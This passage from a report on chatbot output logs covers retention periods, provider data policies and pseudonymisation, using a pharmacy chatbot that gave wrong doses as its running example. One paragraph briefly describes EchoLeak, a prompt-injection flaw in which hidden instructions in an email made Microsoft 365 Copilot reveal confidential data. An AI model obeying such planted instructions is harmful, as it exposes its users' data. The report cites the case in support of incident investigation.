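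### Why certified record software still needs an audit log

HIPAA binds hospitals, but what they can record depends on their software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a certification programme for that software. Certification is voluntary for developers, though many hospitals and doctors need certified products to avoid lower payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people.

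The certification criteria are more specific than HIPAA. ONC's *Auditing actions on health information* (2025) requires the log to follow a technical standard for audit and disclosure logs, record changes to users' privileges, and take its times from a synchronised clock. Tracing also needs accurate clocks. If the clock on one of the pharmacy's servers ran a few hours slow, answers given just after a faulty release went live would have timestamps from before the release, and a search by date could miss them. ONC's *Auditable events and tamper resistance* (2025) adds that the software must not be able to change, overwrite or delete log entries, and must be able to detect whether anyone has altered the log.

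In December 2025 ONC proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would have removed all 13 privacy and security criteria, including those for tamper resistance, audit reports and the accounting of disclosures (ONC, *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*). The narrower final rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). HHS abandoned the plan to remove the 13 privacy and security criteria after most commenters opposed it, according to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026). *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) also reports that the foundational privacy and security requirements survived.

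Certification therefore still requires audit logs, and will continue to when most of the rule takes effect. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, gives that date as 28 December 2026. Gayed notes that the news outlet STAT described the 14 cuts as covering security and privacy requirements. STAT may have been counting criteria from other parts of the programme, such as security tags on summaries of care, which the proposal had also marked for removal but listed separately.

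HHS's reason for keeping the criteria also applies to AI. Health care providers feared that without certification they would have to check whether a product had these functions, and that developers would drop the functions to save money. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to insist on a feature in a contract. Similarly, a small pharmacy that buys a chatbot may need a release number on every answer but have no way to make the supplier add one.

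The final rule did less to protect information about AI itself. Gayed explains that developers of certified software no longer have to show clinicians how a predictive tool was trained and validated. ONC had concluded that busy clinicians made little use of this information. It might have been more useful to someone investigating why a tool had failed, but it would not have shown which patients the failure affected.

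### Access logs and output logs

An access log records who looked at data, while an output log records what a system told someone. This difference determines how much of medicine's experience applies to AI.

| | Access log | Output log |
|---|---|---|
| Example entry | Pharmacist 12 opened record 5501 at 09:14 | Account code 7F2 received a dose of 10 ml from release 3.1 at 09:14 |
| Whose behaviour it mainly reveals | Staff | Users |
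| What it helps to establish | Whether someone snooped | Who received a faulty answer |
| Whether it works without the content | Usually | Rarely |

An access log protects patients' privacy because it mostly records the activity of people who could invade that privacy. An output log mostly records the activity of the people it is supposed to help, so an operator can't cite *I v. Finland* as authority for storing every conversation. The case is a much better argument for recording which employees open those conversations.

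Like the nurse, though, a parent who says that a chatbot recommended twice the right dose, but who didn't save the answer, may need proof that only the other side, here the chatbot's provider, could have kept. An output log would supply that proof, but it would also store the questions of many parents who will never need it.

The retention periods don't carry over easily either. An entry showing that Pharmacist 12 opened a record reveals little about the patient, so keeping it for six years is a modest intrusion. Keeping an output log entry that shows a child's age, weight and epilepsy drug for that long is more intrusive, because the entry is itself a small medical record. ONC's ban on overwriting or deleting entries would also be hard to apply to an output log, since the GDPR requires an operator to delete entries it no longer needs. The software would have to prevent tampering while still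 allowing scheduled deletion.

Medicine's nearest equivalent to an output log is the patient record itself, which contains what the doctor found, prescribed and advised. Hospitals use it to identify whom to contact in a patient recall. They keep these records for years because later treatment depends on them and the law usually requires it, but neither reason applies to most chatbot operators.

Neither kind of log may record what an AI tool inside a record system displays. Suppose a doctor opens a file, and an AI tool displays a summary that leaves out a blood thinner. The access log shows that the doctor opened the file at 10:02. The file still lists the drug correctly, and the summary may disappear when the doctor closes the window. If the hospital later discovers that the tool has been omitting blood thinners, it can list the doctors who used the tool but can't identify which summaries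 were wrong.

If a tool searches 300 files under a doctor's login to answer one question, the access log may make it look as if the doctor read all 300. An investigator looking for snooping could then suspect a doctor who did nothing wrong, or miss real snooping among the automated entries. The log should record the tool's activity separately and name the person who started the search.

### AI note-taking and the deleted audio

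AI note-taking tools, often called ambient scribes, record a conversation between doctor and patient, transcribe it and draft a note for the medical record. The doctor is supposed to check and sign the note. The doctor is the user, but any harm from an error in the note usually falls on the patient.

In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, sometimes invented text nobody had spoken. In a study published that year, Koenecke and colleagues had found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcriptions they tested. More than 30,000 clinicians used a medical tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper, and the tool had transcribed an estimated seven million visits. Nabla erased the audio for what it called "data safety reasons", so nobody could compare the transcripts with the original recordings. William Saunders, a former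 OpenAI engineer, objected that you can't catch errors "if you take away the ground truth".

The 1% figure cannot be applied to Nabla's seven million visits. Koenecke and colleagues used research recordings, many of people with a language disorder, whereas Nabla had adapted the model for medical speech and expected doctors to correct the notes. Once the audio was gone, nobody could measure the real error rate in those visits.

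Nabla's reason was legitimate, because a recording captures a patient's voice and perhaps a remark about a violent husband that the doctor deliberately leaves out of the note. The tool also produces several records that are less intrusive than audio, and each has a different use.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | Who opened the note or recording | What the note or recording contained |
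| Signed note | What later doctors will read | Whether the software or the doctor made a mistake |
| AI draft | What the software wrote before the doctor edited it | What the patient said |
| Prompt and release number | Which instructions and software produced the draft | Whether the draft was right |
| Audio | What people said | What the doctor saw or did in silence |

Suppose a faulty release sometimes drops the word "not", so that "I'm not allergic to penicillin" is recorded as an allergy and a patient who says "I'm not taking my tablets" is recorded as taking them. A clinic uses it for 5,000 visits, and 50 of the signed notes are wrong. The clinic can easily contact all 5,000 patients because every note has a name on it, but finding the 50 wrong notes is hard. The pharmacy has the opposite problem when it keeps its answers without account numbers.

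If the clinic still has the audio, it can run all 5,000 recordings through the corrected release and look for notes that disagree with the new transcripts. If 150 do, staff can listen to the relevant few seconds of each recording. Without the audio, they would have to ask 5,000 patients what they said weeks earlier, or wait until someone notices the errors during treatment. The drafts would narrow the search only a little, because they would show where a doctor had restored a missing "not" but wouldn't show which of the drafts signed unchanged were wrong.

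American audit rules don't ensure that a recording is kept. HIPAA requires controls that log activity in the system where a hospital or its supplier holds the recording. But it leaves retention periods for medical records mainly to state law, and a hospital might not treat the audio as part of the record. A supplier could therefore delete a recording and still have a complete log of who listened to it.

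Under the GDPR, how long a clinic may keep a recording depends on why it made the recording. If the purpose is to produce an accurate note, the clinic needs the audio until the doctor has checked the note, but keeping it for years after that would be hard to justify. A clinic that also wants to find faults in the software would need to state that as a purpose and show that it needs recordings of real patients to do it.

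Patients may need the audio as well. Under HIPAA, they can ask for a correction to their records, but the provider can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete. A patient who says she never told the doctor she drank heavily can then add a statement of disagreement, but if the recording no longer exists, she is in much the same position as the Finnish nurse.

Other patients don't want a recording to exist at all. In a proposed class action in November 2025, a patient of the San Diego hospital group Sharp HealthCare alleged that an AI tool had recorded his appointment without his consent, and that his medical notes falsely stated he had agreed. The recording might be the best evidence of whether anyone asked for his consent, but keeping it would prolong the intrusion he was suing over.

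Drafts and prompts take up less space than audio and reveal less, but a stored draft still contains statements the doctor deleted. If the software writes that a patient drinks heavily and the doctor deletes the sentence, someone who finds the draft during a lawsuit or an insurance dispute might take it for the doctor's first opinion. A clinic that keeps drafts should label them as unreviewed machine output and store them outside the medical record, so that another doctor doesn't mistake them for a diagnosis.

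## What to record and how long to keep it

An operator that keeps a per-user output log must choose what each entry contains and when to delete it. More detailed entries let staff identify affected users more precisely, but do more damage if they leak. Keeping entries longer lets staff trace users affected by faults that take longer to find, but most of the extra entries belong to people whose answers were fine.

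### Four designs for the log

A full log stores the text of every question and answer. A metadata-only log leaves out the text and stores the time, the model version, the feature the person used and a user code. A middle design adds to the metadata either a topic label, such as "children's doses", or a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the answer. The operator can also save a copy of each answer on the user's device instead of keeping a central log.

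Suppose that 6,000 of the pharmacy's 200,000 users asked about doses during the 10 days of the faulty release and received 8,000 dosage answers. Of these users, 2,000 asked about a child. As before, 1,000 answers were wrong and went to 800 users. Suppose also that all the wrong answers were about children.

| Design | Query once the fault is known | Whom it finds | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
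| Full text | Answers from the faulty release that give a child too high a dose | Nearly all of the 800 | Everything the parent typed |
| Metadata only | Everyone who used the dosage feature in that release | 6,000 users, including the 800 | When and how often someone asked about doses |
| Metadata and a topic label | Everyone with an answer labelled "children's doses" from that release | About 2,000 users, including most of the 800 | The same, and that a child may be taking medicine |
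| Copy on the device | Each phone checks its own saved answers | Users who still have the copy, though the pharmacy doesn't learn who they are | Nothing, unless someone gets into the phone |

With the full text, staff can look for faults that nobody anticipated. If the release had also left out a warning against combining two medicines, they could search for answers that lacked the warning. But free text takes work to search, because the same dose can be written as "2.5 ml" or "half a 5 ml spoon". If the pharmacy used software to read the 8,000 answers and it classified 99% of them correctly, it would flag 990 of the wrong answers and 70 of the correct ones. A pharmacist would then have to check 1,060 answers, and the software would have missed 10 wrong ones.

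The metadata-only log holds little information but would prevent most false alarms. Using it, the pharmacy would message 6,000 people and cause 5,200 false alarms, compared with 199,200 if it wrote to everyone. If a fault had spoiled nearly every answer from the release, there would be hardly any false alarms. Metadata can still reveal private information. Someone who opens the dosage feature at three every morning for a month is probably ill or lives with someone who is.

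Topic labels cut the false alarms to about 1,200, but labelling software makes mistakes. If it failed to label one in 20 children's questions, the search would miss roughly 40 of the 800. Labels can also be more dangerous than text because they are easier to search. A thief with a million unlabelled conversations would have to read them to find the embarrassing ones, but could quickly find those labelled "abortion" or "addiction".

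The usual kind of fingerprint, a hash, would be a poor way to find the 800. Changing a single letter changes the whole hash, and chatbots vary their wording, so the 1,000 wrong answers might have almost 1,000 different hashes. A hash is better for checking evidence. If a parent produces a copy of an answer, the pharmacy can hash it and confirm that the chatbot gave it, without having stored the text.

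Other fingerprints, called embeddings, are similar for texts with similar meanings, so staff could use them to search for answers that resemble a known wrong one. But embeddings don't hide the text well. Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that software could exactly reconstruct 92% of passages about 25 words long from their embeddings.

Keeping the copy on the user's device is the most private design, but it fails to reach some of the people affected. If 70% of the affected parents still had the app and its saved answers when the pharmacy published a rule for spotting the fault, 560 phones would display a warning, and the pharmacy wouldn't know who the other 240 parents were.

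AI companies have recently built something similar for business customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can store activity data in the customer's cloud account while Anthropic's software analyses it for misuse and sends any alerts to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system in which OpenAI receives only a limited signal about the type of activity.

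Both systems look for misuse rather than wrong doses, but they show that a company can check records it doesn't hold. Their customers are businesses, so if the pharmacy used one of them, the records would sit in the pharmacy's cloud account, which is still a central log from the parent's point of view.

### A minimal entry for the pharmacy

The entry that the pharmacy proposed in its legitimate-interests assessment does better than a topic label, because it records the facts that make a dose right or wrong. This fuller version adds the drug's strength, the server and an answer number:

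| Field | Example | Why the pharmacy needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 14 March, 09:14 | To match the entry to a fault and delete it on schedule |
| Release and server | 3.1, server 8 | To find answers that came from faulty software or equipment |
| User code | 7F2 | To reach the parent |
| Drug and strength | Drug A, 50 mg per 5 ml | To convert millilitres into milligrams |
| Age and weight | 3 years, 14 kg | To judge whether the dose was safe |
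| Dose shown | 10 ml, twice a day | To find the error and correct it |
| Answer number | 48213 | To match a complaint or screenshot to the entry |

Suppose the safe limit for a single dose of Drug A is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight. The child in the example should get no more than 70 mg at a time, but 10 ml of the syrup contains 100 mg. The query is "all user codes with a dosage answer from release 3.1 in which the dose exceeded 5 mg per kilogram". If the fields are accurate, it returns the 800 users with no false alarms. The query depends on the recorded strength of the syrup, because 10 ml of a syrup half as strong would contain 50 mg, which is safe for this child.

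The entry has to record the dose the parent saw. If the software calculated 5 ml but the chatbot wrote "10 ml", a log of the calculation would make the answer look safe. The pharmacy could avoid this by having ordinary software copy the dose from the entry into the reply, so the two can't differ.

Fields that describe the system reveal very little about users, so the pharmacy can record many of them. With the server field alone, it could trace a routing fault like Anthropic's. Fields that describe people deserve more scrutiny. For example, the pharmacy doesn't need a date of birth if an age in years, or in months for a baby, will do.

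The minimal entry covers only the faults the pharmacy foresaw, which is its one serious weakness. Its fields would not show that the warning about combining medicines was missing.

### Whether to keep complete records

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose keeping much more information about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as buying goods or writing software. Developers and the companies that deploy agents would by default store complete records of the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component. These would include the user's requests, the web pages the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions, along with timestamps, location data and anonymised codes for users and sessions.

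Companies would keep these records for an initial period and extend it if an incident needed further investigation. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's 30-day default as a model for the initial period. Companies could also keep records for longer from the start in riskier settings. Ezell and colleagues' examples are agents that help users make financial decisions, can shop online with users' accounts, or view content about weapons.

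Ezell and colleagues argue for complete records because investigators otherwise have to guess at causes. In 2025, researchers found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the recipient doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but public accounts leave out the details that would explain why Copilot followed the instructions. Ezell and colleagues argue that an investigator would need to see the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and its outputs.

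Complete logs raise a privacy objection because they capture far more than the fault, including information about people who never used the agent. If an agent can read someone's inbox, its log may contain messages from that person's doctor, sister and colleagues. Ezell and colleagues accept that privacy rules and confidentiality agreements can prevent companies from keeping some logs, and recommend balancing the need for complete logs against privacy and storage costs.

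The same conflict appears in the monitoring guidelines in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). One guideline is to capture inputs, outputs and configuration settings so that organisations can reconstruct an incident. Another is to collect only what is strictly necessary, and to avoid health data unless it is essential. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that the two can conflict and leave each organisation to balance them according to its system's risks and its legal duties.

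In the pharmacy case, complete records with a 30-day limit would have exposed every parent's conversation and found none of the 800, because the wrong answers were at least 40 days old. The anonymised user codes could also be a problem. If nobody can link a code to a person, the pharmacy may be able to use the log to explain the fault fully but not to find out whom to call.

Finding a cause also takes far fewer conversations than finding everyone affected. If the pharmacy kept the text of a random 1% of its dosage answers, with no user codes, it would have 80 from the faulty release. About 10 of them would be wrong, which is plenty to work out what happened, and the chance that none would be wrong is about one in 40,000. The pharmacy could then use the minimal entries to find the 800. So the privacy objection to complete records is strong for a common fault in a system that only answers questions.

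The 1% sample is less useful for rare faults. If only one dosage answer in 10,000 were wrong, the sample would probably contain no wrong answers.

The objection is also weaker for agents, because their actions affect people other than the user. If an attacker had used EchoLeak against a company, the company would have needed a record of what Copilot had read and sent to work out whose data had escaped. A reasonable compromise would be to keep records of an agent's actions, such as messages, purchases and deleted files, for longer than the pages it read. If the pharmacy's chatbot could reorder prescriptions, for instance, the pharmacy should keep a record of each order but would rarely need the rest of the conversation.

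### How faults come to light

The right retention period depends on how quickly someone notices a fault, and automated monitors seem worse at detecting AI faults than other software faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and monitors detected the rest. In other cloud services, people reported 13.7%. Sidhu and colleagues treat this as evidence of systemic gaps in automated monitoring.

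The 38.3% includes reports from engineers as well as customers, so it isn't the share of faults that users discovered. Chen and colleagues also point out that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other services, so the figure may have improved since.

One reason to expect a lasting difference is that a computer doesn't register a wrong answer as a failure. Chen and colleagues reproduce an alert from a monitor that is triggered when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. Such a monitor would have missed the pharmacy's fault, because the calls that returned wrong doses all succeeded. Chen and colleagues found that users often identify and report this kind of problem. More sensitive alarms would add to the false alarms, which already made up 11.0% of the incidents in AI services,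 compared with 3.8% elsewhere.

Companies need to make reporting easy if people are going to find many of the faults. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that six clearly describe channels for reporting problems. Six clearly describe monitoring of outputs, and the other five are vague about it. Companies may do more than they publish.

Only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly described ways to attribute outputs after they leave the system. NVIDIA's method is a watermark, which can show that a model produced something but not who received it. The survey has no category for whether a company could list the recipients of a faulty output, so it can't show how many of the 11 could.

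### Deriving the retention period

The operator can trace a faulty output only if its log entry still exists when someone discovers the fault. If D is the delay between the output and the discovery, and T is the retention period, then the traceable share of faulty outputs is the probability P(D ≤ T).

In the pharmacy example, D ranges from 40 to 50 days. Records kept for 30 days reveal none of the wrong answers, records kept for 45 days reveal half of them, and records kept for 180 days reveal them all, though 50 days would have been enough.

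The 500 surviving entries cover half of the wrong answers, but some users received more than one, so the entries could belong to between 300 and 500 of the 800 users. The pharmacy would also have to stop the automatic deletion at once, because with a 45-day retention period it would lose another 100 wrong answers each day and have none left after five days.

The pharmacy can't know D in advance, so it has to estimate how delays vary. The simplest assumption is that an undiscovered fault has the same chance of being found every day. Delays then follow an exponential distribution, and if they average 60 days, the traceable share is 1 − e^(−T/60). The table compares this with a case that has the same average, but in which half of the faults are obvious and take 10 days on average to find, and half are subtle and take 110. It also shows how many entries the log would hold at 800 dosage answers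 a day.

| Retention period | Traceable share, one kind of fault | Traceable share, obvious and subtle faults | Entries in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39% | 59% | 24,000 |
| 60 days | 63% | 71% | 48,000 |
| 90 days | 78% | 78% | 72,000 |
| 180 days | 95% | 90% | 144,000 |
| 365 days | 99.8% | 98% | 292,000 |

Longer retention has diminishing returns because most faults come to light early. In the exponential case, 39% of faulty outputs come to light in the first 30 days, but only about 3% do so between days 150 and 180. Extending the period from 180 days to a year roughly doubles the number of entries but raises the share of faulty outputs found by less than five percentage points.

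In this model, the value of an extra day of storage halves about every 42 days. A drug whose errors are twice as harmful therefore justifies about 42 more days of storage, rather than a doubled storage period. Records also shouldn't be kept once a correction can no longer help.

These percentages are averages over many faults. The outputs of a single fault tend to be similar in age when someone discovers the fault, so the operator usually finds nearly all of them or nearly none. A 95% traceable share is better understood as about one fault in 20 being discovered too late than as 40 of the 800 parents being missed each time.

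Real data on these delays are scarce. Chen and colleagues measured how long AI incidents took to fix, but published the times in arbitrary units because Microsoft's policy was to hide the real numbers. The episodes at Anthropic give a rough idea. The company fixed its 2025 routing fault 30 days after the first misrouted requests, and in 2026 it took up to 47 days to deal with all three of its changes to Claude Code. Many attentive users complained in both cases, so a pharmacy with a subtle dosing error might have to wait much longer.

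Published cases are also biased towards short delays. A fault that nobody notices has no recorded delay, and a service that launched six months ago can't have found a fault that went unnoticed for a year.

An operator can collect its own figures by recording when each fault began and when someone discovered it. The incident report template from Sidhu and colleagues has fields for both dates, with an option to mark them as estimates. The operator should keep the individual delays as well as the average, because the two columns in the table have the same average delay but differ by 20 percentage points at 30 days. It should also be careful about drawing conclusions from only a few faults. If the pharmacy had found all 12 of its past faults within 90 days, the true share of slower ones could still be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level.

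Finding faults sooner is often better than storing data for longer. In the exponential case, the traceable share depends only on the retention period divided by the average delay. If weekly tests by a pharmacist cut the average delay from 60 days to 30, a 90-day log would be enough to trace 95%, which previously took a 180-day log. Parents would also hear about a wrong dose sooner, and the pharmacy would give out fewer wrong doses.

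### Deleting the text before the metadata

The pharmacy could delete each entry in stages instead of applying one retention period to all of it, because the text is more intrusive than the rest.

| Age of the entry | What the pharmacy keeps | What it can do if it discovers a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | The dosage question and answer, the minimal entry and the user code | Find almost any fault and the people affected |
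| 31 to 90 days | The minimal entry and the user code | Find the 800 if the fault is in the dose |
| 91 to 180 days | The date, the release, "child" or "adult", and the user code | Find 2,000 people, including the 800 |
| Over 180 days | Nothing | Publish a general notice |

If delays averaged 60 days and followed the exponential pattern, about 39% of faulty outputs would be discovered in the first stage, 38% in the second and 17% in the third. The remaining 5% would be discovered too late. Later warnings would also be less precise. On day 40 the pharmacy could tell a parent the exact error, but on day 120 it could only ask 2,000 people to check a dose.

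The pharmacy would need to justify each stage. The purpose it stated earlier covers 90 days, so it would have to rewrite that purpose before keeping anything until day 180. It might decide that a vague warning four months later isn't worth the extra storage, unless it had to keep the entries anyway to meet a legal minimum period.

Anthropic already uses staged deletion for some of the data it keeps to enforce its rules. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if its safety software flags a consumer chat as a violation, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Once the text is deleted, someone who disputes a score can no longer point to the conversation behind it. To try to avoid this problem, the pharmacy should have a pharmacist confirm any label of "probable error" before the text is deleted.

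Many companies delete in the opposite order, removing the identity and keeping the text. Anthropic does this with chats that users let it train on, and Google (2025) did it with chats that human reviewers had seen. This makes sense for improving a model, but it does little to help the people who received the answers.

### What the large AI companies keep

In consumer products, the main per-user log of outputs is the chat history. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that saved chats stay in the account until the user deletes them, unless a workspace policy removes them sooner. OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days. Anthropic's 30-day period for consumer chats also starts when the user deletes the conversation. Google's Gemini app deletes chats automatically after 18 months by default, and users can change this setting. If a user turns off activity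 saving, Gemini still keeps chats for up to 72 hours, as TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* also describes.

Different periods apply to APIs, which other companies use to build products on a model. OpenAI keeps logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days by default. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives a period of 55 days for the Gemini API. Google stated in 2025 that it might store prompts sent through its cloud platform for up to 30 days if its software detected suspicious activity.

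Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says that it deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with some exceptions. Its *API and data retention* says that it doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models ("Covered Models"). Both could be true if 30 days is only an upper limit. A pharmacy that depends on those records should get the retention period in writing.

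For Covered Models, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of storage on every platform that offers them, including Microsoft's Foundry.

| Service | Usual period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days. Temporary chats: up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons. Deletion may not reach chats already de-identified |
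| OpenAI API (OpenAI) | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring | Some features store data until the customer deletes it. Approved customers can have zero retention |
| Claude consumer plans (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years, de-identified, with consent to training. 5 years for feedback |
| Claude API (Anthropic) | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for flagged text and 7 for its scores. Zero retention by agreement |
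| Gemini app (Google) | 18 months by default | Up to 72 hours with activity saving off. Up to 3 years for chats that people have reviewed |
| Gemini API (Google) | 55 days for abuse monitoring | |
| Claude Covered Models on Microsoft Foundry (Anthropic) | 30 days | Longer if flagged or if the law requires it |

By default, Anthropic's compliance tools for organisations keep transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines for six years, including sessions in its programming tool. An employer could use these transcripts to find out who had received insecure code long after a consumer's chat history would be gone.

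The API retention periods are of limited use to the pharmacy. Google's 55 days would have covered answers that were 40 to 50 days old, but an API provider normally can't tell which parent typed a question unless the pharmacy sends a user code with each request. Providers keep these logs to catch abuse, so the pharmacy has no reason to expect a provider to search them for wrong doses.

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after replying, with some exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. On Google's cloud platform, customers have to take several steps to achieve zero retention, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

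The terms can also change. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for its most capable models, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Customers in regulated industries objected. Some said they would have to notify their own customers and update contracts if another company held their data, and many wanted their own staff to review anything sensitive. In September Anthropic responded with the system that stores the data in the customer's cloud account. Until that system was ready, it offered eligible customers zero retention on two of the affected models. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models after giving the customer written notice.

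Ezell and colleagues accept that zero retention may make a full investigation impossible, and they suggest limiting which customers can have it. That makes sense where the worry is misuse by the customer. The limit matters less when a pharmacy's chatbot gives parents a wrong dose, because a zero-retention contract binds only the provider and the pharmacy can still keep its own log. If the pharmacy signs such a contract and keeps no log, nobody will have a record of what the chatbot told the parents.

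## Separating the log from the person's identity

Each entry in the pharmacy's log contains a user code, such as 7F2, in place of an account number. The protection this gives the parent depends on how the pharmacy makes the code and who can turn it back into an account. A thief can undo some codes in less than a second, while others are safe as long as the linking key stays secret.

### Random codes and a lookup table

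When a parent first asks about a dose, the software can generate a random code, check that no other user has it, and record the code and the parent's account in a table. This table is the linking key, and the pharmacy can look up the code there to trace someone later. A real code has to be longer than 7F2. Three characters, each a digit or a letter from A to F, allow only 4,096 codes, so about 49 of the pharmacy's 200,000 users would share each one.

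A random code contains no information about the parent, so nobody can work out an identity from the code alone. The weak point is the table, because a thief who copies it can identify everyone in the log. If the pharmacy loses the table, it can no longer identify anyone. The table is itself personal data, as the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) point out, and it needs at least one row for every person in the log. The codes must also be unpredictable. If the pharmacy numbered users in the order they joined, someone who knew that a neighbour had signed up on the first day could guess that the neighbour had one of the lowest numbers.

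### Why a plain hash fails

An operator can avoid keeping a table linking codes to users by using a hash of something it already knows, such as the user's phone number, as the code. The same number always gives the same hash, and nobody can run the calculation backwards. But a hashed phone number is not anonymous, because anyone who knows how the hash is calculated can hash every possible phone number and look for a match.

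A thief can still recover the phone numbers without running the calculation backwards. A ten-digit number has 10 billion possible values, so the thief can hash all of them and see which results appear in the log, exposing every user in a single run. One high-end graphics card can compute about 20 billion hashes a second with SHA-256, a common hash function, and would finish in half a second. A laptop that managed 10 million a second would need about 17 minutes.

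A slower hash function helps, but not enough. The EDPB advises generating codes with functions designed for storing passwords, such as Argon2, which are deliberately slow. If each hash took a tenth of a second, 10 billion hashes would take one processor core 32 years, but 1,000 rented cores only 12 days. An employee who already knew a neighbour's number would need only one hash to find that neighbour's entries.

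### Adding a secret key

A keyed hash, usually a type called HMAC, mixes a secret key into the calculation. A thief who has the log but not the key can't compute the code for any phone number, so trying all 10 billion numbers won't work unless the thief also guesses the key. A random 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and trying them all at 20 billion guesses a second would take more than 10⁵⁹ years.

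The key must be random for this to work. The EDPB's example of a poor key is the date on which the operator coded the data. A thief who had used the chatbot and recognised their own entry in the stolen log would know one phone number and its code. They could test every date in a ten-year period, about 3,650 in all, against that pair almost instantly.

The pharmacy can't reverse HMAC either. To trace a code, it calculates the code for each of its 200,000 accounts and looks for the match, which takes about a second. Anyone who steals the key can also trace codes, even without the list of accounts, by trying all 10 billion phone numbers.

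An employee may be able to misuse the key without seeing it. If they can submit phone numbers to the system that makes the codes, they can build a lookup table from the codes it returns. The EDPB therefore recommends limiting how often the system can run and logging its use. The pharmacy gives about 800 dosage answers a day, so it could set a limit of 1,000 codes a day without disrupting service. Building a table of all its users would then take at least 200 days. The limit wouldn't stop someone from looking up a single neighbour, but the record of use might reveal the lookup.

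### Encrypting the account number

Encryption also uses a secret key, but the holder of the key can reverse it directly. The pharmacy encrypts the account number to make the code and decrypts the code to recover the number. The EDPB generally prefers one-way functions such as HMAC, because they are hard to reverse even for someone with the key, but it accepts encryption where an operator needs to reverse the code easily and is authorised to do so. For phone or account numbers, this advantage of HMAC is small, because someone with the key can try every possible number.

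A bigger advantage of public-key encryption is that the chatbot's servers can write log entries without the private key, which decrypts them. The servers need only the public key, which encrypts but can't decrypt, so a hacker who takes them over can't use it to trace older entries. With HMAC, the servers write codes with the same secret the pharmacy uses to trace them. But public-key encryption must add fresh random data each time, because otherwise anyone could encrypt every account number with the public key and compare the results with the log, the same attack that defeats a plain hash.

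Codes that rely on a calculation can become weaker as computers and code-breaking improve. The EDPB tells operators to plan for this and suggests applying a new keyed function to the old codes, without first restoring the identities. Random codes with a lookup table don't have this problem, which is a good reason to use them for records that an operator must keep for decades.

### Changing the codes over time

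A code that never changes links all of a parent's questions. Separate entries about morning sickness, a toddler's epilepsy drug and antidepressants would together reveal more about a family than any one of them alone. The EDPB advises operators to link as few records as their purpose allows and to use a new code for each transaction where possible.

The pharmacy could use a new HMAC key each day, a schedule the EDPB gives as an example. Two questions from one parent would then share a code only if they were asked on the same day, so a pharmacist could no longer see from the log that the chatbot had given one parent conflicting doses on Monday and Thursday. With public-key encryption, even questions from the same day would have different codes, because each entry is encrypted with fresh random data.

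Even when a patient's code changes, readers can use other fields to link the entries. If the log contains only one three-year-old who weighs 14 kg and takes Drug A, anyone reading it can tell which entries are about that child. The pharmacy could reduce this risk by recording weight in bands, but bands that are too wide would make wrong doses harder to identify.

### From 1,000 faulty entries to 800 people

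Suppose the pharmacy uses daily HMAC keys and gives them to a small key team. A quality-control pharmacist can search the log but has no access to the keys or the list of accounts. They would trace the wrong doses as follows:

1. The pharmacist searches for answers from release 3.1 that gave more than 5 mg per kilogram. The search returns 1,000 entries. Some parents received more than one wrong answer on the same day, so these entries contain 900 different codes.
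2. The pharmacist sends the key team the codes, their dates and the correction for each one. The children's ages and weights stay in the log.
3. The key team checks that the request makes sense. A request to trace 40,000 codes for a fault that produced 1,000 wrong answers should make it suspicious.
4. The team's software takes the keys for the 10 days and calculates every account's code for each day. That is 2 million calculations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.
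5. The software matches the 900 codes to 800 accounts, because some parents received wrong answers on more than one day.
6. The team retrieves the 800 names and contact details. It then deletes the 2 million calculated codes, which would otherwise identify everyone who had asked about a dose in those 10 days.

The account list has to last as long as the log. If 10 of the parents had closed their accounts and had their details deleted, the pharmacy would find only 790 people. It would at least know that some were missing, because their codes would match no account.

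The key team may not need names. In the EDPB's example of a medical advice app, the staff who send the warnings use a device token, an identifier for sending notifications to a particular phone. They can reach parents who never gave the pharmacy their real names, but not those who have since changed phones.

### Who should hold the linking key

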